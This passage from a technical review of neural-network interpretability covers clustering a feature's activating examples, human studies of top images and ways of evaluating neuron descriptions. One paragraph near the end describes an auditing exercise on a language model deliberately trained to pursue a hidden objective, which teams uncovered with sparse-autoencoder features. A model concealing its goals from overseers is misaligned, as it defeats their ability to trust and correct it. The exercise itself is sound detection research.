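The human check is weak evidence because it covered only six features. One of the researchers looked at the five groups for each feature, labelled every group and rated how polysemantic the feature seemed. The paper reports a "high correlation" between these ratings and the automatic score but gives no figure. With six features, even a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.98. K-means had already formed the groups, so the exercise tested the labels but not the grouping. On one polysemantic neuron, the annotator and Gemini agreed about US presidents and special occasions, but the annotator wrote "separation" and "encryption" where Gemini wrote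 "recollection" and "personal experiences".

### Grouping pieces of descriptions

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups statements about a neuron's strongest examples instead of the examples themselves. GPT-4o reads the examples and writes several broad explanations that keep every plausible cue. It then splits these into statements with one condition each, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'." An algorithm groups the statements by the similarity of their embeddings and keeps the most central one from each group.

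GPT-4o then rewrites each remaining statement up to five times, producing eight candidates per round. A fine-tuned Llama model uses each candidate to predict the neuron's activations on other texts, and the method selects the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the true activations.

The researchers applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. Rewriting raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, for example from 0.52 to 0.62 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. The only scored comparison is with the same system without rewriting, so the results show that feedback improves a description, but not whether several descriptions predict a neuron better than one. Chance may also have inflated the winning scores, since each was selected from up to 40 candidates.

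A worked example in the paper shows that a meaning can be lost between the stages. One of the initial explanations of a Llama neuron was about calculation, with words like "Calculate" and "Compute". None of the six final explanations mentions calculation, while three concern the symbol "#" or the start of a comment in code. Because Liu and colleagues group statements, the number of groups partly reflects how many ways GPT-4o found to phrase an idea. That number also doesn't show how many examples each meaning accounts for.

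### Testing each group on new images

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, add a separate test for every proposed meaning. For a neuron in an image classifier, they take the 20 strongest images, crop each to the region where the neuron is most active, and group the crops by visual similarity. A model that matches images with words picks two concepts for each group from a fixed list. An image generator then makes new pictures of each concept, and the researchers measure the *activation rate*, the share of these pictures that activate the neuron above the level that only 1% of ordinary images reach.

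For one neuron in ResNet-18, the groups produced two candidate labels, "Small Round Beards" and "Curly Dense Coat". Only 26% of the generated beard images passed the threshold, compared with 98% of the curly coat images, so the method dropped the beard label. Neither PRISM nor NeuronScope would have given such a clear reason to reject a label.

On ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, against 58% for the best competing method. Much of this lead comes from a verification step, which removes every concept that scores below the initial average and then recomputes the average. For example, if four concepts had rates of 98%, 90%, 40% and 26%, the initial average would be 63.5% and the reported one 94%. Without this step, the ResNet-50 average was 73%. The method also skips neurons that lack a strong preference for some images over others. Leaving out the grouping had a smaller effect,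 lowering the average from 86% to 82%.

The verification can reject true meanings as well as false ones. Oikarinen and Weng's snow neuron also responds to dogs at lower activations. Pictures of dogs might well activate it reliably without reaching the top 1%, in which case the test would wrongly reject "dog". That meaning would also be proposed only if dogs appeared among the top 20 images. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose strong activations because they thought weak ones might lead to ambiguous interpretations. The same test could check weaker meanings if it used groups from lower in the distribution and a lower threshold for them.

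### Grouping examples by what caused the activation

Similar content isn't the only basis for a group. Before its activation function, a neuron's value is a sum over the units that feed into it:

$$z = b + \sum_j w_j h_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the value of upstream unit $j$, $w_j$ is the weight that connects it to the neuron, and $b$ is a constant. Each product $w_j h_j$ is the contribution of one upstream unit. The list of these products, the *contribution vector*, records exactly how the neuron reached its value on a given input. Two inputs have a similar cause if their contribution vectors point in similar directions.

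Suppose a neuron has three upstream units. One responds to things in sequence, another to HTML tags and another to font settings. With invented numbers, its contributions on four texts might be:

| Text | Sequence unit | HTML unit | Font unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Consecutive" rows of a matrix | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| "Consecutive" prison terms | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| A web page's navigation bar | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
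| A web page's font list | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

The totals are close, so the activations alone can't separate these texts. A text embedding would probably group the two web pages together and separate the algebra from the prison terms. The contribution vectors do the opposite, with a cosine similarity of over 0.99 for the two "consecutive" texts and about 0.18 for the two web pages.

The example is based on a real neuron in the small language model Gemma 3 270M. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) divided this neuron into 24 parts according to its contributions. In an ordinary single description, the neuron responds to text about software development and troubleshooting. One of its parts responds to "row-consecutive" minors in matrix algebra and to "a mandatory consecutive term of 120 months". Of two other parts, one responds to HTML tags and page structure, and the other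 to font styles and sizes. The researchers show eight of the 24 parts and don't identify the upstream units behind them, so the shared word "consecutive" is only a plausible cause of the first part's responses.

### From grouping examples to splitting the neuron

Two methods from 2024 group examples by cause without changing the network. PURE, by Dreyer and colleagues, applies k-means to the upstream contributions behind a neuron's strongest examples. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) multiplies the internal state entering a neuron by the neuron's weights, entry by entry, then merges the examples into larger and larger groups until the remaining groups are too far apart.

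Foote used up to 100 examples for each neuron in GPT-2 Small. He took the first 100 he found that activated the neuron above 75% of its maximum, because the top 100 would have been less varied. For one neuron, examples of a common behaviour outnumbered examples of a rare one by almost 50 to 1. If that ratio held in general, 20 random examples would miss the rare behaviour 67% of the time, and 100 would miss it 14% of the time. Grouping makes it practical to look at 100 examples, since a reader can skim a large uniform group and still notice the two that don't belong. The 75% cutoff is a serious limit, though, because it would exclude every recipe for the invented feature.

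Multiplying by the weights reduced the typical distance within a group from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between groups from 0.63 to 0.73. Foote also had the impression that there were fewer errors. But the distances before and after the multiplication were measured in different spaces, so the tighter groups aren't necessarily more accurate.

DUNE goes further and replaces the neuron with several subunits, one for each group. If an upstream unit contributes clearly more to some groups than to others, the subunits for those groups share its weight. Otherwise all the subunits share it equally. The shares always add up to the original weight, so the subunits' values add up to the original value:

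$$\sum_c w_j^{(c)} = w_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_c z^{(c)} = z,$$

where $c$ runs over the subunits, which divide the constant $b$ between them as well. An SAE only approximates the model's internal state, whereas this split changes nothing in the model's output. That says nothing about whether the groups are meaningful, since any division of the weights, even a random one, has the same property.

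Bağcı and colleagues therefore used two measures to compare several ways of splitting neurons in the last layer of the image model DINOv2. *Coherence* is the average similarity, as a percentage, of the 100 images that activate a unit most. *Prediction* is the correlation between a unit's activations on new images and those predicted from a single concept. This second measure takes weaker activations into account.

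| Units | Coherence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36 | 0.10 |
| Neurons split at random | 36 | 0.13 |
| Neurons split by cause, k-means | 53 | 0.36 |
| Neurons split by cause, DUNE's own algorithm | 65 | 0.34 |
| Units from groups of similar internal states | 80 | 0.26 |
| Archetypal SAE, the best SAE at prediction | 52 | 0.33 |

The random split, an important control, creates just as many units but barely improves on the original neurons, so the gains must come from the grouping. Units built from groups of similar internal states have the most coherent top images, yet a single concept predicts them less well than it predicts the units split by cause. The researchers also constructed the two kinds of units differently, so the comparison doesn't only test meaning against cause. It is still a good example of coherent top images giving too favourable an impression of a unit.

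### Strong and weak activations of the subunits

The results for language are less favourable. In Gemma 3 270M, Bağcı and colleagues had a language model describe each unit and use the description to predict its activity on new text. The original neurons scored 62, the subunits 76 and the best SAE 81. In another test, a judge had to find the one passage among five that activated the unit too weakly to belong. The judge was right 20.3% of the time for the original neurons and 20.8% for the subunits, compared with 20% for guessing.

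Both scores improve when weak activations are excluded. With a cutoff at 25% of a subunit's maximum, the description score was 85.5, higher than for any alternative. With a cutoff at 75%, the judge found the odd passage 38% of the time. The subunits are therefore much more coherent at strong activations than at weak ones. This is partly due to how they are constructed, because upstream units that aren't clearly associated with one group still feed into every subunit. But the subunits also had the highest correlation between predicted and true activations, at 0.08 compared with 0.07 for the best SAE. These correlations are so low that none of the descriptions explains much of a unit's activity.

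An intervention gives better evidence that the subunits separate things the model uses. In a model that describes photographs, the researchers found the subunits that supported an object, such as a cake, and set them to zero. They measured how often that object disappeared from the description and what share of the other objects remained. In the best setting for DUNE, the object disappeared in 69% of 2,955 cases and 56% of the other objects remained. The product of the two rates is 39%, compared with at most 32% for the SAEs and 23% for the original neurons across all the settings tested.

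Grouping by cause is limited because it looks back only one layer. If an upstream unit responded to both cat faces and cars, the two would produce nearly the same contribution vector and fall into one group. The method therefore assumes that the network has already separated the concepts by the previous layer. It can also split a single concept. Dogs seen from the front and from the side might activate different upstream units and end up in separate groups, even if the neuron responds to them similarly.

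### The number of groups is partly a setting

None of these methods can simply count a feature's meanings. PRISM always uses five groups, and Kopf and colleagues leave other numbers to future work. Ji and colleagues choose the number with the silhouette score, which compares each example's average distance to its own group, $a$, with its average distance to the nearest other group, $b$:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

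The score is defined only for two or more groups, so on its own it cannot show that a neuron has one meaning.

DUNE uses the HDBSCAN algorithm, which groups points in dense regions and leaves scattered ones out. The researchers don't have to specify the number of groups, but they do have to set a minimum group size and decide how many examples to include. For the same layer of DINOv2, DUNE produced an average of about four subunits per neuron with the strongest 60,000 image tokens, eight with 400,000, and 11 when the researchers also lowered the minimum size from 1,000 tokens to 750. They adjusted these settings to match the number of units in the SAEs, so the counts don't estimate how many things a neuron responds to.

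The quality measures don't identify a best number of subunits either. In the version with about four subunits, reducing the minimum size to 100 lowered the coherence score from 63 to 58 but raised the prediction score from 0.29 to 0.36. Repeated runs on identical data gave subunits that were 92% similar, so the algorithm seems fairly consistent, but it would be more useful to know whether the same subunits appear in a new sample of examples.

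### Topics of the corpus

An algorithm that groups texts by meaning will find recipes, product pages and local news in almost any large sample of a web corpus. A cluster of recipes among a feature's activating contexts is therefore evidence about the feature only if recipes are more common there than in the corpus as a whole.

Kopf and colleagues tested PRISM on random texts, and the best-of-five AUC fell to 0.68. But they also assigned those texts to groups at random, which made a coherent description nearly impossible. Grouping the random texts with k-means would have been a stricter control, because it would show how convincing the descriptions look when the groups reflect only topic.

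Some of PRISM's output suggests that this concern is real. The common themes among its 300 descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons include products and services, business information, and events, as one would expect from web pages in general. One description is a list that includes the health benefits of avocado, colour testing tools and teriyaki chicken wings, so the 20 excerpts behind it probably had little in common. Contribution vectors should reduce the influence of topic, because they exclude information that the neuron's weights ignore.

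### Rare meanings and broad ones

K-means can absorb a rare meaning into a larger group even when the two are clearly different. It minimises the total squared distance between examples and the centres of their groups. Say a common meaning has $N$ examples, which follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ along their widest direction, and a rare meaning has $n$ examples at a distance $d$ from them. Giving the rare meaning its own group reduces the total by about $nd^2$. Cutting the common meaning in half reduces it by about $\tfrac{2}{\pi}N\sigma^2$. With two groups available, k-means therefore separates the rare meaning only if

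$$d \;>\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2N}{\pi n}}.$$

At Foote's ratio of 50 to 1, the rare examples would have to be about 5.6 standard deviations away from the common ones to get their own group. Otherwise the method splits the common examples into two groups and puts the rare examples in one of them. Asking for more groups helps, although the common examples can fill several groups if they vary enough.

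HDBSCAN avoids this trade-off, but it can't form a group below a set minimum size. With 400,000 tokens and a minimum of 1,000, a meaning that accounts for less than 0.25% of the tokens can't form its own group. Its examples either join a larger group or stay unassigned. The unassigned examples are worth reading because they are likely to include rare meanings.

The opposite error is to split one broad concept into several. According to an existing description, one Llama neuron responds to American towns in connection with their universities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope produced three descriptions for this neuron: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and any town in the world. The method counts these as three meanings, although they are one idea at three levels of generality. PRISM handled a similar case better. Nearly all of its five descriptions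 for one neuron mentioned units of time, and their high similarity correctly suggested a single meaning.

Similar wording is only a rough guide to whether two groups belong together. A more direct check is to test one description of both groups on new contexts, since the split is unnecessary if that description predicts the feature as well as the separate ones do.

Researchers also need to score the set of descriptions as a whole. A scorer could accept a context if any description fits, and researchers could then measure recall on random activating contexts and false alarms on non-activating contexts. Adding descriptions raises both. If each of five descriptions wrongly matches 5% of non-activating contexts, and their errors are independent, the set wrongly matches about 23%. A single description of the same total length would be a sensible baseline, because some of the gain from five descriptions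 may come from the extra words.

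## What people learn about models from different sets of examples

Several research groups have asked people to predict a feature's behaviour directly from its examples, without written descriptions, and checked the predictions against the network's actual activations. These experiments all use image models. The results may not carry over to language models, because a person can take in nine photographs at a glance but not nine passages of text.

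### One reference image or eighteen

The most direct test of showing people one example versus several is in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). The features were channels in Inception V1, an image classifier. Each channel responds to the same pattern anywhere in an image, and its activation was averaged over the image. On each trial, a person saw reference images that activated the channel very strongly and, in most conditions, some that activated it very weakly. They also saw two new photographs, one that activated the channel very strongly and one very weakly. They had to pick the one with the higher activation, and were then told the answer. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

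The researchers mainly wanted to evaluate synthetic images, which a program makes by adjusting pixels until the activation is as high as possible. They included ordinary photographs only as a baseline. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with this kind of network judged 45 channels, with nine high and nine low reference images for each. Their accuracy was 92% with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to chance with no reference images. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

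One possible reason is that the network processes synthetic images differently from photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using the same network's output units, each of which represents a known class. Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, a synthetic image for a class produced activations no more similar to those from photographs of that class than photographs of other classes did.

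In their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues varied the number of reference images. The 23 participants, ten of them experts, judged channels from a new set of 80. They were right 73% of the time with one high-activation photograph and 91% of the time with nine high-activation and nine low-activation photographs. With synthetic images, the figures were 64% and 72%. Results from two intermediate conditions, nine high-activation images alone and one image of each kind, suggest that showing more images and including low-activation ones both help, although not every difference was statistically significant.

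Accuracy rises from 73% with one photograph to 91% with 18, but the share of trials on which people know the answer may rise more. If people guess whenever they don't know the answer, an accuracy of $a$ means that they know it on a share $2a-1$ of the trials, which rises from 46% to 82%.

Some of this gain probably depends on the design of the test. A few participants in the first experiment said the low reference images let them work by exclusion. If they recognised the low test image, they knew the other one had to be right. This works because the wrong answer always comes from the very bottom of the ranking, and it would help less in telling an activating image from a near miss. The researchers also measured the channels before the step that turns negative values into zero, so the low images really were lower than the rest, which wouldn't be true of an SAE unit.

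The high test images were extreme as well. In the version with nine references of each kind, the high test images came from the 110 most activating of 50,000 photographs, and the low ones from the 20 least activating. Borowski and colleagues chose extreme images to measure the best performance that the references could support. But this choice lets a person succeed by knowing only what the top 0.2% looks like. For the invented feature that responds to legal text and recipes, the references and the correct answers would all be legal text, so a reader who didn't know about the recipes could get a perfect score.

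More top images give a more reliable picture of a neuron's strongest activations, but not of the rest. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a language model used 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 50 top images to judge whether a neuron had a single meaning. Its judgments began to stabilize at about 20 images.

Variety may also make the task harder for people. One channel in the first experiment was unusually difficult with photographs. Only four of the ten participants chose correctly, compared with nine of ten with synthetic images. The photographs seemed too diverse to the researchers. Ten answers are very few, and this diversity came from the channel itself rather than from a rule for choosing examples. Still, something similar happened to the explainer that saw a random sample for the leftovers feature and missed the pattern.

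Experts did no better than lay participants ($p = 0.44$), which encouraged the same group to recruit crowd workers for larger studies.

### Knowing which part of the image matters

A person can match a photograph to a set of similar ones without knowing which shared property activates the feature. If all the reference images show dogs, the feature might respond to the face, the eyes, the fur or the grass in the background.

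Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by covering part of a picture. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels hidden. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. People had to choose the copy with the higher activation. The researchers assigned 50 crowd workers to each of five conditions and showed them different references:

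| Reference images | Share correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images, nine photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66–68% |

None of the four kinds of reference was significantly better than the others, not even the blurred photographs, which point directly to the important patch. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so inattention can't explain the low scores.

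A person who knew nothing about the channel could have been right 63% of the time by always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible. The references therefore added at most a few percentage points to the accuracy people could reach from the two test pictures alone.

This result is much less favourable than the 92% in the earlier experiment, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation, so some trials may have been hard because the covered patches mattered about equally. A square of fixed size is also a crude way to remove an object. Even so, the experiment suggests that people who see nine good examples may learn to recognise the kind of picture that activates a feature and remain unsure what in the picture activates it.

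### Less extreme test images

Two years later, the group used the original task again with a much larger sample. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people on 767 units in nine image models. About 76,000 responses passed their quality checks. Thirty people answered for each unit, and they again saw nine high and nine low references.

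With extreme test images, people got roughly 80% right for every model. The newer and larger models were no easier to interpret than Inception V1 (GoogLeNet). The researchers then repeated the test on two models, ResNet-50 and a ResNet trained on captioned images, using less extreme test images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation. They left the reference photographs unchanged.

Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile and kept falling as the test images became less extreme. With synthetic references, it came close to chance. Nearly every unit became harder, but the size of the drop depended little on how easy the unit had been at first. A unit that people understood well from its top images could become one of the more confusing ones when the images were slightly less extreme. This is probably the study's most important finding for anyone who uses top examples to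 decide which features are interpretable.

The researchers thought it unlikely that the units respond to something else at lower activations. If a unit had a separate meaning there, they argued, its activations might form separate peaks, and it would be unfair to test people on images from one peak with references from another. They found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, so they expected the harder images to reflect the same behaviour as the easy ones.

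A single peak doesn't rule out two meanings, however. If the activations for two concepts follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and their averages are no more than two standard deviations apart, the combined distribution has only one peak, whatever the proportion of each concept. The neuron in ResNet-50 that responds to snow at high activations and dogs at lower ones shows that a unit's meaning can change with its activation in this kind of network, but nobody knows how many of the tested units behave that way.

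The other explanation is that less extreme images are harder to tell apart. If activations follow a bell curve, the two test images' activations differ by 4.7 standard deviations when the images come from the 99th and 1st percentiles, but by only 2.1 when they come from the 85th and 15th. Someone who correctly believes that a unit detects dogs would still have trouble if one photograph contained a small dog and the other a fox.

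The researchers could have separated these explanations by showing another group references from the whole distribution, then having them judge the same less extreme test images. An improvement would show that top examples had left out something useful. No improvement would suggest that the task itself was the problem, or that people can't make use of a varied set. Because the references always came from the ends of the ranking, the results show that understanding from top images generalises poorly, but not that other images would work better.

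### What the extremes can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues make a mathematical version of the same point. Suppose that a person knows the input where a function $f$ is lowest, the input where it is highest, and its values there, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. They ask how well that person can predict $f$ elsewhere. Guessing the halfway value can never be wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2},$$

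and they prove that without strong assumptions about the function, no method can guarantee anything better.

Suppose a feature's activation depends on one number $x$ between 0 and 1, and a person knows only that the activation is 0 at $x=0$ and reaches its maximum of 1 at $x=1$. The activation could stay at 0 until $x=0.5$ and then climb steadily, or it could climb steadily from the start, reach 1 at $x=0.5$ and stay there. At $x=0.5$, the activation is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the person can't tell whether it is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

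Geirhos and colleagues argue that the result also extends to top photographs, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and differ greatly nearby. People did get 92% right in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, but Geirhos and colleagues say the two test images were chosen for their extremely high and low activations, which makes the task easier than predicting the response to random images. Their theorem also concerns the worst case, so people can still be right about a particular network, but they can't be sure of it from the extremes alone.

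Experiments are needed to show how often trained networks resemble the worst case. The drop in accuracy at the 99th percentile suggests that the problem occurs in trained networks as well as in specially constructed functions.

### Asking people about the whole range

People can also help evaluate descriptions that someone else has written. Asking them whether a description fits the top images measures only recall on those images. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated how well a description correlates with a neuron's activations across all images. Raters saw a description and a page of 15 images and selected the images it fitted, without seeing which ones activated the neuron.

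Rating all 50,000 images in the test set would cost about $600 per description with three raters. A small random sample doesn't work, because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a random sample of 90 images has only a 9% chance of including it.

The researchers used *importance sampling*, which selects informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. If $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ is the label for whether the concept is present, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then the correlation over $N$ images is an average of products:

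$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar a_i\,\bar c_i .$$

Images with a large product contribute most, so those are the ones worth rating. Nobody knows $\bar c_i$ before the raters have answered, but SigLIP, the model that scores how well a phrase matches an image, can provide a rough guess $\hat c_i$. The program draws image $i$ with a probability $q_i$ roughly proportional to $|\bar a_i \hat c_i|$, plus a small constant so that every image has some chance. The estimate from $n$ draws is

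$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{1/N}{q_i}\;\bar a_i\,\bar c_i ,$$

where $S$ is the set of drawn images. The fraction $(1/N)/q_i$ reduces the weight of an image by exactly as much as the program favoured it.

The correction is easier to see with a simpler quantity, the share of images that contain a dog. Suppose ten of 1,000 images contain a dog and a program flags those ten. If half of 90 draws come from the flagged images, each flagged image is 50 times as likely to be drawn as it would be in a random sample, so each time one is drawn it counts as 1/50, or 0.02. The 45 flagged draws add up to 0.9, and dividing by 90 gives the correct share of 1%. A random sample of 90 images would often contain no dogs.

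This approach needed about 30 times fewer ratings than random sampling for the same accuracy. Without an easily obtained guess about the concept, drawing images in proportion to the square of the rescaled activation also works considerably better than uniform sampling. That could be useful for a new kind of feature, when a researcher has little besides activations.

### When the raters are wrong

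In the dog example, each unflagged draw counts for 1.98. A single mistaken "dog" among them would raise the estimate from 1% to over 3%. Rater errors therefore matter a great deal, and they turned out to be common. In a trial with five neurons that had clear meanings, such as lizards, nine crowd workers labelled each of 300 images. Their answers disagreed with the dataset's own labels 13% of the time. (Some of the disagreements may be the labels' fault, since the dataset gives each photograph one main label even if it contains several objects.)

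To deal with this, the researchers treated each answer as evidence rather than as a fact. If a concept has a 1% chance of being present before anyone has looked, and two raters both report it, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.87^2}{0.01 \times 0.87^2 + 0.99 \times 0.13^2} \approx 0.31 .$$

A majority vote would have counted the concept as certainly present. SigLIP's estimate can replace the fixed 1% prior. If that estimate is 50%, two positive answers raise the probability to about 98%. This change reduced the number of ratings by roughly another factor of five. The calculation assumes that raters make independent mistakes at the same rate everywhere, which seems optimistic, since two people may well mistake the same husky for a wolf.

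With both improvements, 90 images and two raters per image cost $0.72 per description. The researchers could then compare five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, for a total of $720. The methods were:

- Linear Explanations, limited here to one concept per neuron
- CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to concepts with a model trained on images and captions
- INVERT, which picks the label whose images most reliably activate the neuron more than other images do
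- Describe-and-Dissect, the captioning method of Bai and colleagues
- MAIA, an AI agent that can run its own experiments on a neuron

The table gives the average estimated correlation. "People only" uses the fixed 1% starting probability, and "with SigLIP" uses the model's guess.

| Method | ResNet-50, people only | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B/16, people only | ViT-B/16, with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
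| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |

Linear Explanations scored highest in every column. Two of the study's four authors, Oikarinen and Weng, had developed both it and CLIP-Dissect, which came second on average. That isn't improper, but the test suits Linear Explanations, which also chooses its concepts by correlation. The version in the study relies on SigLIP, which influenced the choice of images in every column. In the columns where people supplied the labels, Linear Explanations leads the runner-up by 0.021 and 0.028, while each average has a standard error between 0.011 and 0.018.

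The researchers attribute the winning method's advantage to fitting the whole range of activations, whereas methods that look only at top images tend to give overly specific descriptions. This is plausible but can't be the full explanation, because INVERT also compares activations across all the images and on average did only about as well as the two methods that rely on language models. Those two ran on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, so newer models might narrow the gap.

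### Typical examples and exceptions

Work on summarising datasets offers another way to choose examples for people. In *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) proposed showing both *prototypes*, which are typical members of a dataset, and *criticisms*, which are members that the prototypes represent badly.

Their method, MMD-critic, first picks prototypes whose overall distribution is as close as possible to that of the data. It then looks for places where the two still differ. With $k(x,y)$ as a measure of similarity between two examples, the difference at $x$ is

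$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x, z_j),$$

where the $x_i$ are the $n$ examples in the dataset and the $z_j$ are the $m$ prototypes. A positive value means that examples like $x$ are more common in the data than among the prototypes. The criticisms come from places where $w(x)$ is far from zero, with an extra term that keeps them from all being alike.

For the invented feature, a small set of prototypes might contain only recipes, since 90% of the activating contexts are recipes. Legal texts would then have positive values of $w$, and some could appear as criticisms. Unlike diversity-seeking selection, this method is unlikely to pick an unusual example if the dataset contains no others like it, because such an example contributes little to the first average and so has a small $w$.

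Kim and colleagues tested the idea in a pilot study with people. According to a NeurIPS reviewer's summary of the paper, participants performed best when they had both prototypes and criticisms. This is encouraging for mixed displays, but it is a pilot result, and participants were trying to understand a dataset rather than a feature inside a network, where the strength of each activation also matters. Criticisms also come from the same collection as the prototypes, so they provide no evidence about precision.

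### Looking for a model's mistakes

Auditors usually care more about what is wrong with a model than about any one feature. Some tools help by grouping similar inputs on which the model makes many errors. A person looks at a group, guesses what its members have in common, and concludes that the model has trouble with inputs of that kind.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson and colleagues studied how people use groups of images on which a model does badly. They mainly warn that a description can fit most of the images in a group even though the model doesn't do badly on all images of that kind. Suppose 18 of the 20 images in an error group show snow. The description "the model fails in snow" then fits 90% of the group. But if the test set has 600 snowy images and the model is right about the other 582, its error rate in snow is 3%, which may be no worse than usual. The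 90% corresponds to recall, but the conclusion that the model fails in snow depends on something closer to precision. The same mistake is easy to make with a feature whose examples are all harmful requests.

Johnson and colleagues also found that different people formed different hypotheses from the same group. Similarly, annotators studying BERT sometimes found patterns in random sentences, and in PRISM a researcher and a language model labelled some of the same groups differently. An auditor's first interpretation of a group is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to check on new inputs. Johnson and colleagues suggest using the disagreement, since several people's guesses cover more of the possible errors than one person's.

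In an exercise that Anthropic published in 2025, four teams investigated a language model that the company had deliberately trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams discovered the objective, using SAE features along with other techniques such as searching the training data and probing the model's behaviour. The exercise is good evidence that features can contribute to an audit, but it didn't test how to present them. A team that can search the training data can also correct a misleading label in ways that may not be available to an ordinary user.

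*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to everyday auditing. The researchers gave participants a tool called SAEfarer and met with each for two hours by video. After some practice, they examined a model that sorts news articles by topic, looking for features associated with the "Sports" label, features associated with errors, and anything surprising. For each feature, the tool's table shows how often it is active, a histogram of its activations, the model's error rate, the most likely labels and one top example.

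This display gives far more information about the activation distribution than a list of top examples, but the only text in the table still comes from the top of that distribution. If a feature's top example is about tennis and most of the errors occur on business stories that activate it weakly, an auditor could easily blame the errors on tennis. The histogram would show that weaker activations exist, but not which texts produce them. All the participants used SAEfarer, so the study can't show whether they would have reached different conclusions with another selection of examples.

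### The missing comparison

No study described here shows people top, stratified and clustered examples of the same features and compares what they learn. Recent human studies still mostly use top images. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), three annotators compared the 16 top images of one neuron with those of another and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". This is a reasonable way to check a score for coherence among top images, but it doesn't test the rest of the distribution.

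In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants (initially 21) saw five top images for each of two SAE units, one for bare branches and one for water. They then predicted activations on five top images and five random ones, rating each of 16 patches per image as low, medium or high. The random images make this more demanding than a test on extremes alone, although a sparse unit will be inactive on most of them. Participants took an average of 25 minutes to cover two units, so human tests this detailed quickly become impractical.

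A language model can do the same task as human participants on a far larger scale. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) has GPT-5.6-Terra predict which of two images activates an SAE unit more, using 5,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and image model. Depending on the condition, GPT-5.6-Terra receives top images alone, top and bottom images, or top images together with versions in which the researchers have strengthened or weakened the feature. This is close to the design that Borowski and colleagues used with people. However, no condition includes examples from the middle of the distribution, and a language model may not benefit from the same examples as a person.

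The missing experiment wouldn't be especially expensive. For a test with two choices, detecting a difference $d$ between two displays takes roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

answers per display, where $p$ is the typical accuracy. (This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.) With an accuracy of 75%, a difference of five percentage points takes 1,200 answers per display. A difference of two points, similar to the gap in detection scores between top and random examples when a language model was the reader, takes 7,500.

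Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that 200,000 answers would cost about $25,000. At that price, comparing three displays with 7,500 answers each would cost a little under $3,000. The actual cost would be higher, because answers about the same feature aren't independent and reading a passage takes longer than looking at a photograph. The test inputs would also have to come from the whole activation distribution and include near misses, or top examples would have the same advantage they had in 2020.

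## How to display the evidence about one feature

Researchers and auditors usually read about a feature on a web page that shows a short description, some examples and a few statistics. These pages already contain part of the evidence a reader needs to judge the description, and most of the rest would take little compute to produce.

### What a Neuronpedia page shows

Neuronpedia describes one SAE unit in Gemma 2 2B as "terms related to 'density' in various contexts". The page names GPT-4o mini as the explainer and gives the corpus as 36,864 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile. It also lists the output tokens that the unit makes most likely, including "density" in several spellings, the Chinese word for density, and ρ, the symbol for density in physics. These tokens support the description and don't depend on which texts someone chose as examples.

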